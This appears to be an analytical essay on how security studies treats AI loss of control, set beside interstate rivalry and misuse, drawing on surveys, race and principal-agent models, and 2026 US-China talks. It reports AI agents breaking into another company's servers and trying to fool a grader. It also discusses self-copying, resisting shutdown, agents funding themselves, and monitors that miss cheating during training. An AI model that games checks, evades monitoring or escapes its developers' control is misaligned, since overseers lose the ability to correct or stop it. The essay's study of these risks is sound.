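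More than 100 scientists, officials and company staff from 13 countries met in Singapore in May 2026 to update the Singapore Consensus, and the new edition appeared in July. It judges that current AI systems lack the abilities needed for a loss of control. It describes assessing the risk as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science", although researchers can now measure some of the component abilities, such as a system's ability to copy itself to other machines or resist shutdown. The participants treated these measurements as early evidence about those abilities, not as evidence that today's systems could escape control altogether.

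These are good grounds for the weak version of the state-centred view, but the two panels are not independent. The Singapore text cites the International AI Safety Report for its judgement on current abilities, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the report and sat on the steering committee in Singapore. Their agreement is therefore little stronger as evidence than one panel's opinion.

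Both judgements also came before the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August. The panels might well reach the same conclusion today, since OpenAI regained control of its agents, but the attack is more direct evidence than a laboratory test of one ability.

The Singapore participants also said that loss of control could begin with someone deliberately releasing a highly autonomous agent and letting it support itself. They noted that some existing agents had already earned cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. Blaming the person who released such an agent would not help anyone stop it.

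Their priorities cover seven policy areas, including cyber misuse, biological and chemical weapons, child safety and loss of control, but not war or arms races. The omission is weak evidence of how they would rank interstate competition, because they considered only technical research, not policy.

### Where podcast guests part ways

Surveys record what people believe but rarely why. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the reasons in interviews on the Lex Fridman Podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. They used nearly all of its first 493 episodes, from April 2018 to March 2026.

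Two language models separately summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, and a third compared the summaries with the transcript and merged them. The models then broke each guest's reasoning into a conclusion and its premises. They labelled every premise as a definition, a present fact, a forecast, a claim about causes or a value judgement, and filled in premises the guest left unstated.

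Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The models paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one, leaving out pairs from the same speaker. They judged the two conclusions inconsistent with each other in 82% of the 9,182 remaining pairs. They then looked for the conflicting premises and separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if a root disagreement were settled.

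| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

About two thirds of the root disagreements are about causes or forecasts. Claims about present facts are the most common kind of premise but lead to relatively few of the disputes. For example, the computer scientist Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who studies AI safety, agree that extinction would be terrible and mostly agree about what AI can do now. But LeCun thinks developers can add safeguards step by step because AI will improve gradually, and that good AI systems can counter rogue ones. Yampolskiy replies, in effect, that an existential disaster leaves no second chance to correct a mistake.

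The weak and strong versions of the state-centred view differ in a similar way. Their dispute over whether today's control will last is partly about forecasts and partly about causes, so in principle evidence could settle it more easily than a clash of values. Koçak and colleagues also mention an earlier project in which experts with opposing views worked together for months. Those experts had the same kind of disagreements, and their views still hardly converged.

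Eight guests argued, in almost the same words as the tool framing, that AI systems are tools without a will of their own, so the danger to civilisation comes from human misuse and not from AI acting by itself. Twelve argued that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would displace or destroy humanity. Seven feared that a few organisations or states would use AI to control whole populations, perhaps permanently.

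Koçak and colleagues divide the guests into optimists and pessimists, but these camps do not match the two sides of the argument over AI as a tool, so their totals do not show how many guests were state-centred. The eight who blamed human misuse count as optimists because they doubted that AI itself would threaten human survival, even if they thought misuse was very serious. The seven who feared authoritarian control count as pessimists, although their argument also concerns what powerful people do with a tool.

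Two doctoral students checked 200 chains of reasoning against summaries written by language models and accepted 196 without reservation. They used the same 30 summaries as in an earlier round, after which the researchers had improved the method. The models alone decided where two arguments conflicted, apart from a few labels that the researchers corrected. The numbers of guests also depend on whom one host invited, so the split of twelve to eight does not show how experts in general are divided.

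### Whose opinions these are

People who answer surveys may differ from those who don't. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), researchers contacted 2,652 authors from two leading conferences in 2019. Those who replied had published less influential work on average than those who didn't, and were more likely to work at universities. Grace and colleagues looked for similar distortions in 2023 and found none large enough to change their results much.

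AI Impacts thinks its 2024 sample includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences from which it drew names. It is hard to say which way this skews the results. Staff at these companies see the newest models first and might be more alarmed by them, but they also have a financial interest in the technology. Koçak and colleagues found that guests from industry were less often pessimistic than other guests.

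The respondents' limited expertise is a bigger problem for comparing the three dangers. AI researchers know a good deal about whether a model will follow instructions, but have no special knowledge of deterrence, arms races or how governments behave in a crisis. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents may lack expertise in the non-technical influences on AI. Security scholars understand deterrence and crises but have no special knowledge of AI models, and none of these surveys sampled them or security officials. Neither group's ranking of all three dangers would deserve much trust, though each could usefully estimate the part it knows.

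Some prominent people have become more worried since the summer. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, now sees "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). The Korea Times reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in September that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards.

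These people chose to speak, and less worried people have less reason to do so. The same applies to interviews the non-profit Palisade Research published with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, one of them put the chance of human extinction at about 50% and another at 10% or more. Palisade admits that it found them through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. Asked about marketing, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her salary.

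Repeating the AI Impacts survey with the same questions would show whether opinion in the wider field has also changed. The latest answers date from December 2024, when no AI agent was known to have broken into another company's servers on its own.

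## Whether security studies leaves out loss of control, and whether it can take it in

The surveys did not sample security scholars, so their publications are the best guide to how they see the three dangers. Critics say these scholars publish very little about loss of control. Even if that is true, it may not matter much, provided the field's existing ideas can explain loss of control once scholars turn to it.

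### What reviewers have found

Bode's *AI Technologies and International Relations*, published in the RUSI Journal in 2024, reviews the scholarship and identifies four dominant themes: the balance of power, disinformation, governance, and ethics. It also describes three newer lines of work, which rethink what technology is, look beyond the idea of an AI arms race, and ask which actors matter. Loss of control is not one of these seven themes, although writers on governance do discuss risk and safety in general.

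Bode finds that strategic scholars mostly add AI to their existing theories, such as Waltz's structural realism, and see no pressing need for new concepts. Some treat technology as a set of neutral tools that states use for their own ends. Others think technology follows its own logic and states can only adapt to it. This second view concerns the course of technological change, not loss of control over AI systems. Someone who holds it can believe that nobody will be able to stop the spread of AI weapons and also that every such weapon will work as its operators intend.

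The field has argued for longer about weapons that choose and attack targets without further human action. Much of the worry is that commanders will hand over the decision to kill, which is close to passive loss of control. That worry has little to do with software that works around its instructions.

Srivastava and Bullock (2024), in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, call recent overviews of AI in international politics "largely state-centric", citing one by Horowitz and colleagues. They mainly object that such overviews neglect companies. They also allow for AI agents whose goals conflict with those of the people and organisations that made them, but this is a smaller part of their argument.

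The strongest criticism comes from Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026). In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, they write that international relations scholars have focused "overwhelmingly" on narrow AI, meaning systems that work in only one domain, and that any analysis of an AI race that ignores loss of control is "drastically incomplete".

None of these authors counted articles, so they don't show how large the neglect is. The charge about narrow AI is also becoming outdated, since Payne's nuclear games, for example, used general-purpose language models. But Payne was testing the models as decision-makers in a human conflict, not studying loss of control.

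Some work in security studies does address loss of control, and Rendall and colleagues cite several examples. They cite Kareem Ayoub and Kenneth Payne's 2016 article in the Journal of Strategic Studies when discussing the danger of conflict between humans and AI. In a 2025 RAND essay collection on the AI race, co-edited by Horowitz, Miles Brundage warned that unbridled competition invites disaster. The Institute for Security and Technology, which ran the 2025 exercises on loss of control, is also a security organisation. But when Rendall and colleagues explain why an AI system might escape control, they rely mostly on philosophers, AI researchers and blogs, which suggests that security scholars have borrowed the idea more than they have developed it.

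### Reasons to leave it out

In *Theories of AI and the Necessity of Moving Between Disciplines*, Burton thinks scholars already have much of the theory they need. The security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself frighten others into arming, helps explain arms races in AI. Theories of international institutions help explain attempts to regulate AI. He adds that talk of existential threats from AI serves political and commercial purposes, such as raising money for military projects.

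Burton may be right about the motives, but the same suspicion applies to the danger that state-centred analysts take most seriously. Rendall and colleagues quote the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. If a threat is suspect because somebody profits from it, both are suspect, and only evidence about each can show whether one is more credible than the other.

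Burton's theories assume that technologies are embedded in human, social and political systems, and that scholars already know a good deal about how these systems work. That assumption served well for earlier technologies, but it is less reliable for the July attack on Hugging Face, in which agents divided up work among themselves without anyone asking them to. Burton wants scholars of AI to spend as much time on computer science journals as on those in their own field.

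The political scientist James Fearon objects in the RAND collection that superintelligence is hard to define constructively because it is by definition something we can't yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat that is hard to conceive of, as viruses were before modern medicine, isn't necessarily improbable. They are right about probability, but they concede much of Fearon's point when they compare people who speculate about how a superintelligence might disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Theorists can't say much about how a contest with such a system would go, but they can say more about existing systems, which also act outside their instructions.

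### Rivalry as the cause

A state-centred theory can most easily take in loss of control by treating it as a product of rivalry. Rendall and colleagues describe how a race to build AI could lead to it. A race leaves less time to work out how to align AI systems with their makers' goals, diverts money and staff from safety research, encourages secrecy and makes it harder for rivals to work together on safety. Because unsafe systems are quicker to build, a developer that skips precautions may finish first. Developers that would otherwise be careful then cut corners because they expect others to.

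A simple model shows how much danger a rational government might accept. Suppose that two equal rivals can each develop advanced AI carefully or in a rush. Careful work is safe, and if both are careful, each has an even chance of finishing first. A government that rushes alone will certainly finish first, but it loses control of its system with probability r. Count finishing first as 1, seeing the rival finish first as 0, and a loss of control, which harms both, as −K. If the rival is careful, being careful too is worth 1/2 and rushing is worth (1 − r) − rK, so rushing pays if

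r < 1 / (2(1 + K)).

| How bad loss of control seems (K) | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|
| 0 (no worse than defeat) | 50% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 4 | 10% |
| 49 | 1% |

The top row represents the attitude behind the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, cites the slogan and warns that officials might tolerate a "double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind. In this model, officials would tolerate such a risk only if they saw the gap between defeat and catastrophe as less than about four times the gap between victory and defeat.

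In this model, if the rival is already rushing, rushing is always the better choice, because a careful government would suffer from the rival's catastrophe anyway. If r is above the threshold, governments that trusted each other would both be careful. This is a trust dilemma, and Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is one. If r is below the threshold, each government would rush even if it were sure the other would be careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term that a 2025 RAND paper on the race by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon uses in its title. The disagreement matters because better communication can solve a trust dilemma, whereas a prisoner's dilemma also needs enforcement. Nobody has measured r or K, so the model can't settle the disagreement.

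Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion in 2024. He thought the United States should race because a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to make AI safe. Rendall and colleagues answer that China might attack before it fell too far behind, and that Washington might not use its lead for safety. Both objections are plausible but uncertain. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a leading developer will sometimes give up time for safety, though it gave up only weeks, and did so after its agents had broken into another company.

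Rivalry explains why a government would accept a risk of losing control of AI, and why that risk might grow as developers drop precautions, but not why the risk exists. Governments that raced to build obedient tools would have accidents, but their tools wouldn't look for ways around the safeguards. An analyst who blames rivalry can therefore keep the focus on states, but can't explain what the system does while treating it as a tool.

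Loss of control doesn't need rivalry either. Rendall and colleagues mention the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor decides the outcome for everyone. Suppose each of n developers has a probability q of mistakenly judging a dangerous project to be safe, and that their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

A 2020 study that Rendall and colleagues cite found 72 research projects on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental tasks) in 37 countries. If q, each developer's chance of making the mistake, is 1%, the chance that at least one makes it is about 52% with 72 developers and about 5% with five. Five is probably closer to the number that could afford such a project today, since a few companies own most of the chips, but the number will rise if powerful AI becomes cheaper. One of these developers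 could make the mistake even if they were all on excellent terms.

The evidence that governments are racing is also mixed. Rendall and colleagues think it isn't obvious that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they take the American decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China as a sign that Washington hasn't consistently raced either. Published accounts of the July attack don't trace it to rivalry between governments, though competition between companies may have contributed.

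### Loss of control as failed delegation

Political scientists also have a theory about agents that don't do as they are told, called principal–agent theory. In it, a principal delegates work to an agent that has its own interests and knows more about its own actions than the principal does. In *Armed Servants* (2003), Peter Feaver used the theory to explain when soldiers carry out their civilian leaders' wishes and when they shirk. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama applied the idea of delegation to AI in 2025.

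In its simplest form, the theory says that an agent who gains G by disobeying, is caught with probability d and then suffers a penalty F will obey if

d × F > G.

If a soldier would gain 10 by disobeying and has a 20% chance of being caught, the soldier obeys when the penalty is greater than 50. Leaders can raise the chance of detection, raise the penalty, or choose soldiers who gain less from disobeying.

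This theory fits some of the behaviour of AI agents surprisingly well. The agents in the July attack expected a grader to punish cheating, and many of them responded by trying to fool it. Managers who monitor people for misconduct sometimes get the same result. The theory also makes sense of AISI's finding that one extra sentence about what was out of scope prevented most of the attacks. An employee can likewise interpret a vague contract to suit themselves.

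An analyst who accepts the principal-agent account gives up the tool framing almost entirely, because a tool has no interests and hides nothing from its owner. States remain in the theory as principals, along with companies. That makes the account attractive to security scholars, who already apply it to armies and rebel groups.

The difficulty is the penalty, because a court can imprison a soldier but it isn't clear what would count as punishing an AI system. Developers can retrain the system, but that is more a way of changing it than of deterring it, and it affects only the misconduct that somebody notices. Suppose a model cheats in 100 training runs and a monitor catches 90 of them. If the developer penalises those 90, the other 10 still earn their reward, so training discourages the cheating the monitor catches and encourages the kind it misses. Threatening to shut the system down would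 work only if the system wanted to keep running, which would also give it a reason to resist shutdown. The July agents made little effort to keep themselves running, so that threat would probably have had little effect on them.

Principal–agent theory also assumes that the principal can always dismiss the agent. Rendall and colleagues think a superintelligence could copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it switched on. No system has done either on a scale that prevented its owner from stopping it. If one did, it would no longer have a principal in any useful sense, and the theory would hardly apply.

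### A third kind of threat

*Superintelligence Strategy* treats loss of control as a threat in its own right, alongside rival states and rogue actors such as terrorists. Its authors, a safety researcher, a former head of Google and the then head of a company that supplied AI training data, write in the language of national security. Their best-known proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, is modelled on nuclear deterrence. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project by cyberattack or, in the extreme case, by striking its data centres.

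This division corresponds closely to interstate competition, misuse and loss of control. It drops the assumption that every serious threat starts with malicious people or rival governments, and it lets an analyst compare the three without first tracing loss of control back to a rival. But it still relies on states to deal with all three. Listing loss of control separately also doesn't explain how it happens, so an analyst would need one of the other accounts as well.

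Sabotage could still lower the risk. A government that fears for its data centres has a reason to run a less reckless project, which is less likely to escape control. Rendall and colleagues are unsure that cyberattacks would be enough, and find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over a project that looks harmless. They add that a state might take that risk if it thought the rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, as the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba.

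The threat of sabotage influences an AI system only through its builders. Once the system is outside their control, a rival could still try to destroy it but would have no one to deter. Nuclear deterrence worked, as far as it did, because leaders on each side wanted to survive and could hold back their own forces. An escaped system might have no goals that a state could threaten, or might be running in so many places that no single strike would stop it.

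Rendall and colleagues also consider treating the AI itself as a party to the conflict. Humans might fear that an AI was about to gain the upper hand, and the AI might expect them to shut it down. Each side could then have a reason to strike first even if both would rather cooperate, which is the security dilemma again. They suggest that a superintelligence beyond human control might end up ruling over states. Their view keeps much of realism's logic but drops the assumption that states will always be the strongest actors.

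A security dilemma needs two parties that last long enough to make promises and keep them. The July agents would have been poor parties to a deal, because none of them could speak for the rest, and a promise from them would not have bound the agents running on another model that later used their keys. More capable systems might cooperate better, but that could also make them harder to stop.

Wang, who now runs AI at Meta, published an essay in November 2026 warning that humanity could lose control of the technology. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him as finding it "hard to imagine" that people could stay in control of a far more capable superintelligence. The warning is partly against his interest, because his company is trying to build very capable AI, but it also advertises how powerful he expects that AI to be.

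### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The 2026 talks between the United States and China show how two governments treat loss of control when they have to put something in writing. During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the two leaders agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

Most of the advice they then received started with misuse. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, proposed limiting the talks to shared technical risks such as cyber threats, weapons-related misuse and reliability failures. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* expected the two sides to begin with cybersecurity and biological misuse, and perhaps reach loss of control later. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, suggested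 using the International AI Safety Report's three categories: misuse by non-state actors, malfunction of advanced AI, and systemic risks. The report classes loss of control as a malfunction, so the Chinese proposal gave the most scope for discussing it.

Chinese President Xi Jinping then visited Washington in late September and hosted Trump in Shenzhen in November. The table compares what each side said about misuse and human control.

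| Date in 2026 | Source | On misuse and other risks | On human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late September | Chinese account of the Washington talks | The two sides can "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" | AI "must be kept under human control" |
| 25 September | White House fact sheet, passage on the dialogue | An exchange of views on "risks and benefits" | No mention |
| 26 September | Chinese State Council, passage on the dialogue | An exchange of views on "risks and benefits" | No mention |
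| About 10 November | Speech by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | Prompt warnings of serious incidents | "Keeping human judgment firmly in command" |
| 19 November | Chinese account of the Shenzhen talks | Guarding against AI safety risks | AI should always remain under human control |
| 20 November | Bessent on CNBC | US labs need a lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models | No major military operation without a person involved |

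Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*, and War on the Rocks (2026) report the Chinese wording from September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts on the dialogue. The texts agree on almost everything except the name of the technology, which the White House calls "super intelligence". *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes Bessent's speech, and *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, relays Xi's words in Shenzhen.

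The two governments agreed to talk, to hold the next exchange in or by November, and to open a channel for reporting incidents. It isn't clear whether the November exchange took place separately from the leaders' meeting. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. War on the Rocks adds that the agreement has no means of enforcement or verification, and therefore considers the dialogue a confidence-building measure, like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, rather than arms control.

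The phrases "misuse" and "human control" appeared in China's accounts of the talks but not in the joint commitments. "Human control" could mean several things. For an AI safety researcher, it usually means that people can direct and stop a system. In 2024 the two countries had used similar words about decisions to launch nuclear weapons. War on the Rocks notes that China also views AI risks in terms of regime security, so Beijing might consider a system out of control if it merely escaped the Communist Party's supervision.

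The most specific understanding is about war. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said the leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this. Such an agreement would rule out a machine launching a major attack by itself, but not an officer approving whatever the system recommended. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions belong to humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

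The incident channel could be useful for loss of control even if its designers were mainly thinking of war. A government whose hospitals were under attack by another country's runaway agents might reasonably think that country had ordered the attack. The other government could prevent retaliation by quickly explaining that the agents came from its country, that it had not ordered the attack, and how to block them. But it could only do this once it knew about the agents. OpenAI took nine days to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, and for most of that time an American official on the hotline would have had nothing to report.

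Neither government accepted limits on what it builds. On 24 September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the matter "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice, according to Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping says US, China have ‘responsibility to ensure AI development’*. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he rejected global regulation in November. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's remote access to advanced chips. A state-centred analyst could have predicted most of this, but would have had more trouble predicting that both governments would talk about keeping AI under human control, since there is no need to do so if AI is only a tool.

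### Who can prevent it and what causes it

Defenders of the state-centred view still have a strong reply, which is that only governments and companies can do much to prevent an AI system from escaping control, whatever the cause. They own the chips, and the order that switched off Fable 5 showed how quickly a government can remove a model from use. Agreements to slow down, testing rules and limits on what agents may access all need somebody with authority over developers. On this view, security scholars have little reason to study AI systems as actors, because any useful advice will go to states and firms anyway.

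Most of this is right as a claim about remedies, but it is a bit too strong. No government can recall open-weight models, and Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Researchers outside government and industry may also find better ways to align AI. But for now, few others have the power to stop a dangerous project.

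It does not follow that states and firms cause loss of control, or that studying them is enough to explain it. Only governments can impose a quarantine, but studying governments alone would not explain an epidemic. Officials need to know how the disease spreads to decide whom to isolate and for how long.

The remedy for loss of control also depends on its cause. If the main cause is carelessness, liability and inspections should work fairly well. If it is racing, companies and governments need an agreement that they can verify. If nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably obedient, even a careful company without competitors would risk losing control, and the remedy is more research and perhaps a delay in building such systems. Rendall and colleagues favour collaboration on safety research partly because it could help even if attempts to limit development fail. An analyst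 who looked only at rivalry would probably recommend better deterrence, which does nothing to make systems reliably obedient.

States may not prevent a danger even if they are the only actors who can. Washington and Beijing could both regard loss of control as a disaster and still each wait for the other to slow down, as in the model of the race. Security studies already covers in depth why governments fail to cooperate, so it could help with this problem without changing many of its theories. It would have to learn from computer science how often AI systems disobey, under what conditions, and how quickly people notice.
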